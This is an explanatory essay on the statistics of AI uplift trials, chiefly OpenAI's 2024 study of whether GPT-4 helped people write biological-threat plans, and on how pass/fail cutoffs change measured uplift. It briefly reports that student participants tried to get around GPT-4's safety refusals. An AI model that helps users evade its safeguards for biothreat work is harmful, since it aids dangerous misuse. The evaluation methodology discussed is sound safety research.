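# Pass/fail cutoffs on expert-graded plans and their effect on measured AI uplift

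## How a plan-writing trial produces its scores

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms, one that may use the model and one that may not. They give both arms the same task and compare the results. AI companies and governments use these trials, along with other evidence, to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Researchers can't let participants actually cause such harm, so in many trials participants write plans, experts score them, and the researchers compare the arms' scores.

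Researchers can compare the arms' average scores, or they can pick a cutoff, count each plan at or above it as a pass, and compare the shares of passes. They can also test each task separately or pool the tasks. The same plans may show a clear uplift under one choice and very little under another. All of these choices come up in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports a trial in which 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats, half of them with help from the language model GPT-4.

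### The internet-only arm

A model that correctly answers a dangerous question may not make anyone more dangerous, because a web search might give the same answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore define harmful uplift as the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they want the unassisted arm to keep its search engines and documentation. In a made-up example, people with a model average 6 on a 10-point scale, people with the internet average 5.5, and people relying only on memory average 2. The model group scores 4 points higher than the memory group but only half a point higher than the internet group, and the half point is what matters for judging whether releasing the model changes anything. OpenAI reasoned the same way. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could share information relevant to biological threats, but not whether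 it made that information easier to get than the internet did.

Participants are assigned to arms at random because, if they chose their own, the more motivated ones might choose the model and score higher for unrelated reasons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, makes the same point about workplaces: people who adopt AI may differ from those who do not, so their better results would not prove that the AI helped.

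For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and found that the choice of comparison varies widely. Some studies allow the group without AI only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what that group could use. The interviewees also worried about participants in this group cheating by using AI, which is easy for anyone with a browser. OpenAI threatened to disqualify its internet-only participants for any use of generative AI, including the AI features built into search engines, and had a proctor watch the experts' screens.

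Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of it can affect how they work. Researchers can at least keep the graders from knowing who had one.

### Participants and tasks

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience in biology, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each cohort to work with only the internet and the other 25 to work with the internet and GPT-4. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from them about students in general.

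Students used the standard GPT-4, which refuses many dangerous requests, while experts used a research-only version that answered without refusing. OpenAI observed that students spent non-trivial time trying to get around the safety mechanisms, and a rough text search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and about 1% of expert ones. If experts gain more from the model than students do, the cause could be their expertise or the less restricted model, and the trial has no arm that separates the two.

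Each participant did five tasks, one for each of OpenAI's stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and based each on a different process and agent, so that no participant's five answers would form one usable plan. Participants took the tasks in random order, in case they got better at searching or prompting along the way. They had five hours in a supervised session. Most needed about three, and only 2 of the 100 ran out of time.

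The assisted arm received some training in using language models, but nobody had to use GPT-4, and a few participants never did. The trial therefore measures the effect of access to a model, which is smaller than the effect of using it well if participants neglect it when it would have helped. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly notes about a later laboratory trial it helped run that such trials measure a model's capability and people's skill in using it together.

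### From answer to score

OpenAI recorded five outcomes for each task. The computer supplied the time taken, and participants rated the difficulty themselves from 1 to 10. Experts scored the other three, also from 1 to 10:

- Accuracy: whether the answer included all the key steps.
- Completeness: whether it included the practical detail needed to carry those steps out.
- Innovation: whether it found a novel approach to the task.

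Gryphon Scientific wrote a separate rubric for each task, with point-by-point criteria drawn from a model answer. One of its specialists, a virologist with over a decade of experience assessing biological threats, scored the answers. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. The human graders did not know which arm an answer came from, though they may sometimes have been able to guess, because answers from the assisted arms tended to be longer.

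Only a 10 on the accuracy scale stands for a completed task, and even a 10 is a score for a written document. OpenAI measured access to information, not whether participants could make anything, and it notes that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) group the study with other text-based tests of planning and information retrieval, which they contrast with their own trial of hands-on laboratory work.

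Accuracy points also depend on which steps a participant missed. A participant who missed an early step in one part of a rubric got no points for the more advanced steps in that part, because in practice the early failure would have blocked everything after it. Suppose one part lists five steps in sequence, each worth a point. An answer that misses only the fifth step earns 4 points, but an answer that misses only the first earns 0, which is less than the 2 points earned by an answer that gets only the first two steps right.

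The score in this example records how far a plan gets before its first error. That is reasonable to record, but it is a bad measure of how much the writer knows, because one missing fact can lower the score by 1 point or 5, depending on where it falls. A score of 8 is better than a score of 7, but the step from 4 to 5 may not represent the same difference as the step from 8 to 9. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal. The step from 9 to 10 is also the only one that turns a failing plan into one that the rubric counts as successful.

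An average counts every point equally. If the assisted arm of 25 people outscores the other arm by 0.88 points on average, the difference comes to 22 points across the arm. Those points could come from 22 people whose weak plans each scored one point higher, or from four people whose plans scored 10 instead of 5, plus two points elsewhere. These are very different results for anyone worried about misuse, so OpenAI ran a second analysis with a cutoff of 8 out of 10.

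### The average differences

OpenAI reported that, averaged over the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts with only the internet, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. In both cohorts, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy in almost every task, and on magnification and formulation, access to the model brought the students up to the level of experts without it.

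The other outcomes showed almost no effect. Innovation scores were low everywhere, perhaps because participants stuck to techniques they knew would work. The model did not save time or make the tasks feel easier.

OpenAI described the accuracy result as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. It was even more cautious about completeness, because those scores may partly reflect differences in writing habits. Language models write at length, while a person reading web pages may find a detail, and even recognise it as important, without writing it down.

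### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

Random assignment sometimes puts the stronger participants in the assisted arm, which then scores higher even if the model is useless. Significance tests address this possibility. For example, in a very small trial, three people with a model might score 6, 7 and 9, and three without it might score 3, 4 and 5.

If the model had made no difference, these six people would have got the same scores in either arm, and only the random draw would have decided which arm each score was in. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. Only one puts the three highest scores in the assisted arm, so the chance of a result this favourable to the model is 1 in 20, or 0.05. This is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model has no effect. It is not the probability that the model has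 no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below a preset level, usually 0.05. A significant difference can still be too small to matter, as the American Statistical Association stressed in a 2016 statement recounted in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

The calculation above is a one-sided test, because it counts only outcomes that favour the model. A two-sided test would also count the opposite extreme, in which the assisted arm has the three lowest scores, and the p-value would double to 0.10. One-sided tests make uplift easier to detect, but they ignore the possibility that the model lowers scores. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 without, and the one-sided p-value was as high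 as 0.759 because the assisted group did slightly worse.

OpenAI used two kinds of one-sided test, the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test. The t-test divides the difference between the arms' average scores by a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance, which depends on the spread of the scores and the number of participants. For the six scores above, the averages are 7.33 and 4, and the p-value is about 0.017. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It pairs each assisted participant with each unassisted one and counts how often the assisted one scored higher. Here that happens in all nine pairs, which gives the p-value of 0.05 calculated earlier.

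If the 9 were a 10, the order of the six people would be the same, so the Mann-Whitney p-value would stay at 0.05. The t-test would give a p-value of about 0.026, which is weaker evidence than before even though the assisted arm did better, because the extra point widens the spread within that arm. On an ordinal scale nobody knows how large the step from 9 to 10 is, which is one argument for a test that ignores its size. In its trial, OpenAI ran a t-test for each outcome, task and cohort, then repeated the comparisons with the Mann-Whitney test. After correcting for the number of tests, it found no significant differences with either method.

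With 25 people per arm, that is weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no help. A study's power is the probability that it detects a true effect of a given size. If we assume that scores on one task have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 2.5 points, and the model truly adds 0.88 points, a one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level would reach significance only about one time in three. Correcting for multiple tests would lower that chance further. Reaching the usual 80% power would take about 100 people per arm, or a true effect of about 1.8 points with 25 per arm.

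OpenAI acknowledges that its trial could detect only very large effects, and Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the underpowered studies that in their view dominate the field. They recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), however, treats power as a less strict requirement for a descriptive study than for a hypothesis test. It suggests an assisted group of at least 100 people for a different reason, which is that researchers may want to observe a success that occurs about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, more than a third of trials would record no such success.

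Money and time limited the number of participants in OpenAI's trial. OpenAI also wanted to involve as few people as possible, because each such trial leaves its participants better informed about biological threats.

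## How OpenAI turned accuracy scores into passes and fails

OpenAI found that GPT-4 raised average accuracy by less than a point. To judge whether an increase of that size mattered in practice, it counted the people in each arm who scored at least 8 out of 10, its "threshold for increased concern". It did this only for accuracy, not for completeness or innovation.

### From scores to passes

Each participant had five accuracy scores, one per task. OpenAI replaced every score of 8 or more with a 1 (a pass) and every lower score with a 0 (a fail). It called this binarizing, though statisticians usually call it dichotomizing. For example, a participant who scored 9, 8, 7, 7 and 4 would get two passes and three fails, and so would one who scored 8, 8, 3, 2 and 1, even though their average scores would be 7 and 4.4.

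For each task, OpenAI then compared the number of passes in the two arms using Barnard's exact test. It also added up each participant's passes, for a total between 0 and 5, and compared the two arms' totals using a t-test and a Mann-Whitney test. It repeated both comparisons at cutoffs of 7, 9 and 10. With five tasks and two cohorts, each cutoff required ten Barnard's tests.

The rule about missed steps made passes harder to get. In OpenAI's description, someone who made an early error lost the later points only in the same part of the rubric, but that could be enough to rule out a pass. If a rubric had two parts worth five points each, anyone who missed the first step of either part could score at most 5, however good the rest of the plan was. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, slightly overstated the effect by writing that someone who made an early error and got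 everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

### Comparing passes on one task

OpenAI published the counts and p-values of this analysis in tables, as images, and its text repeats none of them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticised the study, copied out one row, the experts' results on the formulation task at the cutoff of 8:

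| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Internet and GPT-4 | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Both arms | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The pass rate was 4% without the model and 16% with it, a difference of 12 percentage points, or three people. Marcus drew attention to the fourfold ratio between the two rates.

The best-known test for a table like this is Fisher's exact test. As in the earlier example with six people, it holds the number of passes fixed at five and counts the ways random assignment could have split them between the arms. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose which five of the 50 experts pass. In 316,250 of them, exactly four of the five are in the assisted arm, and in 53,130 all five are. Together these make up 17.4% of the possibilities, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.17.

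Fisher's test is conservative when there are few passes. With five passes in total, a 5–0 split in favour of the model has a p-value of 0.025 and a 4–1 split has a p-value of 0.174, with no possible values in between. A researcher who sets the significance level at 0.05 is therefore effectively using 0.025, and will miss more true effects.

Barnard's test drops the assumption that exactly five people had to pass. If OpenAI ran the trial again with 50 new experts, two might pass, or nine. Each arm could have anywhere from 0 to 25 passes, which makes 676 possible tables, while Fisher's test considers only the six that have five passes in total. Barnard's test works as follows:

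1. Assume that everyone in both arms has the same probability of passing, *π*.
2. Work out the probability of every possible table. For *a* passes in one arm and *b* in the other, it is C(25, *a*) × C(25, *b*) × *π*^(*a*+*b*) × (1 − *π*)^(50 − *a* − *b*), where C(25, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* people out of 25.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the tables that favour the model at least as strongly as the real one. A common version of the test ranks tables by the difference in pass rates, divided by how much that difference would typically vary by chance.
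4. Repeat this for every value of *π* from 0 to 1, and take the largest total as the p-value.

The last step takes the largest total because nobody knows the true value of *π*. This keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any value of *π*. On the formulation row, the total is about 0.05 if *π* is 2%, 0.117 if it is 7% and 0.111 if it is 10%. The largest total occurs near 7%, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.12.

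Barnard's test often gives a lower p-value than Fisher's for the same table. These are the one-sided values for some possible results with 25 people per arm:

| Passes, internet only | Passes, internet and GPT-4 | Fisher's test | Barnard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.117 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.174 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.049 | 0.026 |

If one person (4%) passes this task without the model, six people (24%) have to pass with it before either test gives a p-value below 0.05, even without correcting for running ten tests. If nobody passes without the model, three passes with it would be significant under Barnard's test but not under Fisher's.

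Barnard's test also has more power than Fisher's. If the true pass rates were 4% and 16%, as in the formulation row, a trial with 25 people per arm would detect this fourfold difference at one-sided significance about 22% of the time with Fisher's test and about 38% of the time with Barnard's. Some statisticians still prefer Fisher's because the total number of passes gives almost no information about whether the arms differ. But OpenAI argued that in this kind of evaluation a false negative may be far worse than a false positive, and if so, Barnard's test is the better choice.

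OpenAI does not say whether its Barnard's tests were one-sided or how it ranked the tables, so its own p-value for formulation may differ from 0.12. A two-sided test would give roughly twice that, and none of these values is close to significant.

The results don't show that GPT-4 made no difference on formulation either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 6 percentage points lower with the model to 31 points higher. The ratio is even less certain, with an interval from about 0.5, which would mean the model halves the number of passes, to about 33. If one more expert in the internet-only arm had scored 8, the observed ratio would have been 2 instead of 4.

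### Adding up the passes

Each participant's total number of passes gives the analysis more information than a single pass or fail, because it combines all five tasks. A small advantage on every task can therefore add up. If a model raised the chance of passing each task by 10 percentage points, participants would pass half a task more on average.

OpenAI found no significant difference between the arms on these totals, at a cutoff of either 7 or 8. It still described the effect sizes for experts as "moderately large". An effect size is usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

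With 25 people per arm, an effect can be moderately large and still not be statistically significant. An effect size must be at least about 0.47 to reach significance in a one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level, or about 0.57 in a two-sided test. If OpenAI used the usual measure of effect size and did not apply a stricter significance level, its effect sizes were below those values, so they were medium at most.

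If the totals had a standard deviation of 1.2 passes, an effect size of 0.45 would be about half a pass per person, or 13 or 14 extra passes across the 25 assisted experts. Many people would want to know about a difference like that, but this trial would probably have failed to confirm it.

A pass on any task also counts equally toward the total, so an expert who passes only ideation has the same total as one who passes only formulation. But each task had its own rubric, and an 8 on one doesn't necessarily represent the same achievement as an 8 on another. Only 5 of the 50 experts passed formulation, while ideation was the only task on which more than a handful of people scored 9 or 10.

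### Why the cutoff was 8

OpenAI had a sound but limited reason for using a cutoff. It wanted to know whether the model increased the number of tasks that people completed at a worrying level, and an average score cannot show this.

This is a reason to have a cutoff, but not to set it at 8 in particular. The rubric suggested a cutoff of 10, the score for a completed task. OpenAI argued for a lower one because scores approaching 10 are also reason for concern. That is plausible, because someone who has nearly everything right may find the missing detail later, especially without a five-hour limit. But the same argument could justify a 7 or a 9. It also implies that concern grows gradually as scores rise, whereas a cutoff of 8 treats an 8 like a 10 and a 7 like a 1.

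OpenAI says it used a cutoff of 8 and considered the others. It does not say how it chose between them, or whether it did so before seeing the scores. Marcus calls the choice arbitrary.

The timing matters because a researcher who has seen the scores can pick the cutoff that gives the result they want. Suppose six assisted participants and one unassisted participant score 8 or more, while nine assisted and six unassisted participants score 7 or more. The one-sided Fisher p-value is 0.049 with a cutoff of 8 and about 0.27 with a cutoff of 7. The researcher could choose 8 to report an effect or 7 to report none, and make either choice sound reasonable afterwards.

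There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. It also published the results at the other cutoffs, which is the best remedy once the scores are in, because readers can at least check whether the conclusion depends on setting the cutoff at 8.

OpenAI did not know what level of performance would be dangerous, and it lists the difficulty of translating scores into a risk threshold among the trial's limitations. It adds that the dangerous level probably changes over time, as the technology for turning online information into physical threats becomes easier to get.

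Even if everyone agreed that a plan becomes worrying at a score of 8/10, someone would still have to decide how many more people need to reach that score before the model counts as a serious risk. The formulation row has three more passes among 25 experts, and the 8/10 cutoff doesn't settle whether three is too many. OpenAI had hoped to build a "tripwire", a result that would signal the need for caution, but it left open how to set one in advance.

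### What happened at each cutoff

The comparison across cutoffs came out as follows:

| Cutoff | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|
| 7 | More experts passed with GPT-4; no significant difference on any task or on the totals; moderately large effect sizes on the totals |
| 8 | Similar to the results at 7 |
| 9 | Very few people passed, except on ideation; no useful information |
| 10 | Same as at 9 |

With a cutoff of 8, OpenAI also reported that more people passed with GPT-4 on almost all tasks. According to Marcus's reading of the table, more experts passed with GPT-4 on all five tasks.

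The agreement between the results at cutoffs of 7 and 8 is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate trials. Everyone who passes at 8 also passes at 7, so the two analyses can differ only because of people who scored exactly 7. If few people did, the results would almost have to be similar. The agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI got its result by choosing 8 over 7, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 people in each arm.

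At cutoffs of 9 and 10, so few experts passed most of OpenAI's tasks that the analysis could hardly have detected an effect, even if GPT-4 had been responsible for every high score. If only two of 50 experts pass a task, the one-sided p-value is 0.24 with Fisher's test and about 0.10 with Barnard's, even if both were in the assisted arm. Fisher's test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least five experts pass.

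So few people scored a 10, the cutoff with the clearest meaning, that OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-4 made a fully successful plan more likely.

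## What the choice of cutoff does to the measured uplift

An invented trial shows how much a result can change when nothing changes except the cutoff. It has 25 people in each arm, like each cohort in OpenAI's trial, and a single task scored from 1 to 10. These are the numbers of people at each score:

| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
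| Internet and model | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are made up. They average 5.40 without the model and 6.28 with it, and the difference of 0.88 points matches the one OpenAI reported for its experts' accuracy. The uplift is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03 on both a one-sided t-test (*t* = 1.94) and the Mann-Whitney test.

The first row would become the second if 22 of the 25 people gained one point each and the other three gained nothing. Two people would move from 3 to 4, five from 4 to 5, six from 5 to 6, five from 6 to 7, three from 7 to 8 and one from 8 to 9. In this example, the model gives nearly everyone the same small benefit, whether their plans are good or bad.

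### The same scores at six cutoffs

Here is what happens when a researcher turns these scores into passes and fails:

| Cutoff | Passes, internet only | Passes, internet and model | Difference in pass rates | Ratio of pass rates | p-value, z-test | p-value, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 (88%) | 24 (96%) | 8 points | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 17 (68%) | 22 (88%) | 20 points | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
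| 6 | 11 (44%) | 17 (68%) | 24 points | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 6 (24%) | 11 (44%) | 20 points | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 3 (12%) | 6 (24%) | 12 points | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 4 points | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The p-values are one-sided. The z-test divides the difference in pass rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance, then uses a bell curve to convert the result to a p-value. This approximation is rough when only a few people pass.

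A researcher who used a cutoff of 6 and a z-test could report a significant uplift of 24 percentage points. With a cutoff of 9, one person passed without the model and two passed with it, which is no evidence of uplift. Fisher's test is more conservative and gives no significant result at any cutoff.

The difference in pass rates is largest near the middle of the scale because most people score there. A one-point gain affects the pass rate only if it takes someone over the cutoff. At a cutoff of 6, this happens for the six people who would otherwise have scored 5, while at a cutoff of 9 it happens only for the one person who would otherwise have scored 8. The pass rate at either cutoff leaves out the other gains.

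With whole-number scores, the difference in average scores equals the sum of the differences in pass rates at all the cutoffs. Here the pass-rate differences are 8, 20, 24, 20, 12 and 4 percentage points, which add up to 88, or 0.88 of a score point per person. Comparing averages therefore uses all six rows of the table, while an analysis with a single cutoff uses only one.

### Difference and ratio

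In this example, the model raised almost everyone's score by one point. But as the cutoff rises from 6 to 9, the difference in pass rates falls from 24 percentage points to 4, while their ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.0. A reader would conclude from the differences that the model helps mostly with mediocre plans, but from the ratios that it helps most with excellent ones.

This happens whenever scores follow a bell curve and the model shifts the whole curve upwards. Snapinn and Jiang, two statisticians at the drug company Amgen, worked through this case in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (2007). In one of their examples, a treatment raises the average by half a standard deviation, and the cutoff moves up from the point midway between the two averages. All the figures below are theirs except the ratios, which follow from their pass rates:

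| Cutoff, in standard deviations above the midpoint | Pass rate, untreated | Pass rate, treated | Ratio | People per arm needed to compare pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 1.5 | 133 |
| 1 | 10.6% | 22.7% | 2.1 | 197 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 3.3 | 689 |

The treatment is the same in every row, but the ratio keeps growing as the cutoff moves further into the tail of the curve, so anyone could get a bigger ratio on paper by raising the cutoff. A higher cutoff also makes the effect harder to measure. The last column shows how many people each arm needs for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the study compared averages instead, 84 people per arm would be enough in all three cases.

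In the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.6 at a cutoff of 6, and from about 0.2 to 21 at a cutoff of 9. If one more unassisted person had scored 9 instead of 8, the ratio at that cutoff would have been 1 rather than 2.

The highest possible ratio also depends on how many people pass without the model. If 44% pass without it, the ratio can't exceed 2.3 even if everyone passes with it. If 4% do, the ratio could be as high as 25. A ratio of 2 would mean that 88% pass with the model in the first case and 8% in the second, so it is risky to compare ratios between tasks or trials with different pass rates.

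The difference is usually more useful for estimating how many more people could produce a plan of a given quality. If 1,000 people similar to the participants tried the invented task, the model would add an expected 240 plans that score 6 or more, or 40 that score 9 or more. The 40 may well be the greater concern, because a plan that scores 9 is closer to working. Whether they are depends on what someone could do with a plan at each score, which neither the difference nor the ratio measures. If a report gives both pass rates, readers can calculate the difference and the ratio.

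### How much information a cutoff discards

A cutoff of 8 treats scores of 3 and 7 alike, so a pass/fail analysis needs more people than an analysis of the scores themselves to detect the same effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a formula gives how many more are needed.

Suppose the model raises everyone's score by a small amount *δ*, measured in standard deviations, and there are *n* people in each arm.

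1. The difference in averages is *δ*, and it typically varies by chance by √(2/*n*). Dividing one by the other gives *δ*√(*n*/2). The larger this number, the easier the effect is to detect.
2. Let *p* be the share of unassisted people who pass, and let *z* be the distance from their average to the cutoff in standard deviations. The shift raises the pass rate by about *δ* × φ(*z*), where φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. This height reflects how many people are close enough for a small gain to take them over.
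3. The difference in pass rates typically varies by chance by about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
4. Dividing the difference in pass rates by its chance variation gives *δ* × φ(*z*) × √(*n*/(2*p*(1 − *p*))).

The required number of people depends on the square of these signal-to-noise figures. Squaring both and dividing the second by the first gives the efficiency of the cutoff:

efficiency = φ(*z*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

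An efficiency of 0.5 means that an analysis of passes and fails needs twice as many people as a comparison of averages. The table applies the formula to 25 people per arm, and to the roughly 100 per arm that the earlier power calculation for a 0.88-point effect called for:

| Share passing without the model | Efficiency | 25 people per arm are worth | People needed to match 100 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
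| 50% | 0.64 | 16 | 157 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 9 | 292 |
| 4% | 0.19 | 5 | 517 |

Even the best cutoff, which is at the average score, discards about a third of the information in the scores. A cutoff that only 4% of people pass discards about four fifths, and 4% was the pass rate of OpenAI's internet-only experts on formulation at a cutoff of 8. If the scores on that task followed a bell curve, which the pass rates can't confirm, converting them to passes and fails lost about as much information as dropping 20 of the 25 experts in each arm.

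The formula is exact only for very small effects. A larger effect pushes more assisted people past a high cutoff than the formula predicts, so it is somewhat easier to detect. For the 0.88-point effect in the power calculation, computing the sample size directly at a 4% pass rate gives about 420 people per arm instead of 517. That is still four times as many as a comparison of averages would need.

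The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, reached the same formula by working out how much a correlation between two measurements weakens when a researcher splits one of them into high and low. He calculated efficiencies of 0.64 for a split at the average, 0.44 for a split one standard deviation away and 0.27 for a split 1.5 standard deviations away. In one of his examples, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation. Splitting one variable at the average reduces this to 57%, the same as discarding 30 of the 80 people and keeping the original scores for the rest.

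In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) simulated a sample of 50 in which two variables were related. Splitting one variable at its median raised the p-value for that relationship from 0.03 to 0.15. Of the 958 articles they reviewed in three leading psychology journals, 110 had split a variable this way, mostly without giving a reason.

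These two papers are mainly about splitting an explanatory variable, such as a personality score, whereas an uplift trial splits the outcome. The loss is similar, and there is evidence of it in real trials. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study of 21,435 medical trials that he did with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About two thirds of the trials had an outcome with only two values. Those trials had more participants on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but produced less precise estimates and fewer significant results. The comparison can't show how much of this was due to dichotomizing, because some outcomes, such as death, naturally have only two values, but it suggests that researchers underestimate how many people a pass/fail outcome requires.

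An average assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, which may not hold when scores are only ordinal. The Mann-Whitney test avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores. For scores that follow a bell curve, its efficiency is 3/π, or about 0.95, so it loses the equivalent of about 5% of the sample. A cutoff also avoids the assumption but loses at least 36%, so ordinal scores are a reason to use a test based on order rather than to dichotomize.

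### Effects that only a high cutoff detects

The efficiency formula assumes that the model helps everyone by the same amount. A model might instead do nothing for weak plans and supply the last missing details for strong ones.

A second invented example starts from the same 25 unassisted people. This time the model has no effect on anyone who would have scored 6 or less, but it turns every 7 and 8 into a 9:

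| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Internet and model | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The average score rises from 5.40 without the model to 5.72 with it, a difference of 0.32 points. The t-test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.27 and the Mann-Whitney test about 0.38. At a cutoff of 7, six people pass in each arm. But at a cutoff of 9, one person passes without the model and six pass with it, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.049 with Fisher's test and 0.026 with Barnard's.

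This model is probably more worrying for misuse than the first one. It adds 8 points across the arm, compared with 22 for the first, but all 8 go to people who were already close to a working plan. A safety team that looked only at averages would probably miss this.

Averages can also hide an effect if the model helps some people and misleads others. Suppose two arms have the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 point without the model and 1.5 points with it. At a cutoff 1.5 points above the average, about 7% of unassisted people pass and about 16% of assisted people do. Snapinn and Jiang discuss a medical case of this kind, in which some patients seem to benefit and others seem to be harmed. They find it difficult to say whether such a treatment is worthwhile, since the harm to some patients counts against the benefit to others. The judgement is easier in a misuse trial, because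 making hopeless plans even worse doesn't make up for improving good ones, even though the two effects can cancel out in an average.

A cutoff can be the better choice if the feared effect is concentrated near the top of the scale. *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, a 2002 article on dichotomizing, allows it only when scores are highly skewed or when the relation between two variables is not a straight line. Cohen argues that even then, researchers who suspect an unusual pattern should keep all the scores and analyse the pattern directly. That is good advice with several hundred participants, but with 25 per arm there may be too few high scores to describe the pattern, and the data may only support counting the people at the top.

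But a stronger result at a high cutoff is not enough to show that the model has this kind of effect. MacCallum and colleagues generated 10,000 random samples of 50 people in which two variables had a weak true correlation of 0.10. Splitting one variable at the median always weakens the true relationship, but the measured correlation rose by chance in 4,126 of the samples. With a true correlation of 0.30, it still rose in 2,430. A larger effect after dichotomizing may therefore reflect a concentrated effect or just luck, and it is hard to tell which from a small trial.

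### Choosing the best of several cutoffs

A researcher who tries several cutoffs and reports the one with the lowest p-value is more likely to mistake luck for uplift. Suppose a model has no effect, and that in both arms 56% of people are expected to score at least 6, 34% at least 7, 18% at least 8 and 6% at least 9, as in the first invented trial with its two arms combined. A one-sided z-test at one cutoff gives a false positive about 5% of the time. Testing all four cutoffs and reporting the lowest p-value raises this to about 14%, using the normal approximation.

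If the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The actual chance is lower because the same people pass at several cutoffs. But the overlap is only partial, so each extra cutoff still raises that chance.

Choosing the best-looking cutoff also tends to exaggerate the measured uplift, because that cutoff is often the one where chance favoured the model most. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) warn that this approach overestimates the difference, perhaps considerably, and makes the confidence interval too narrow. They say that researchers should never use it. Altman, Lausen and colleagues devoted a 1994 paper to the problem, *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*.

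A researcher can correct the p-value for the search over cutoffs by shuffling the 50 scores between the two arms thousands of times. After each shuffle, the researcher picks the cutoff with the lowest p-value, then counts how often that p-value is at least as low as the one from the real trial. This works because the cutoff is chosen the same way in every shuffled trial as in the real one. In the first invented trial, the lowest z-test p-value at cutoffs from 6 to 9 is 0.04. The bell-curve approximation suggests that correcting for the choice among these four cutoffs would raise it to about 0.13.

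Medical statisticians worry mostly about researchers who search for a positive result. A model's developer may prefer a negative one, which is even easier to get because it requires no search. If the pass rates in the first invented trial were the true ones, a new trial of the same size would have about a 60% chance of showing a significant difference in averages. With a z-test on passes, the chance of a significant difference would be about 50% at a cutoff of 6, 30% at a cutoff of 8 and 13% at a cutoff of 9. A developer who chose 9 before the trial would follow the rule against choosing a cutoff afterwards and would still usually find no significant difference.

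Besides committing to a cutoff in advance, researchers therefore need a rough estimate of how many people will pass without the model, perhaps from a small pilot, and enough participants to detect a worrying change in that number.

### The dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for decades about the same practice, which they call responder analysis. In a responder analysis, researchers measure an outcome such as weight or pain on a scale, choose how much improvement counts as a response, and compare the shares of treated and untreated patients who responded. The arguments apply fairly directly to uplift trials.

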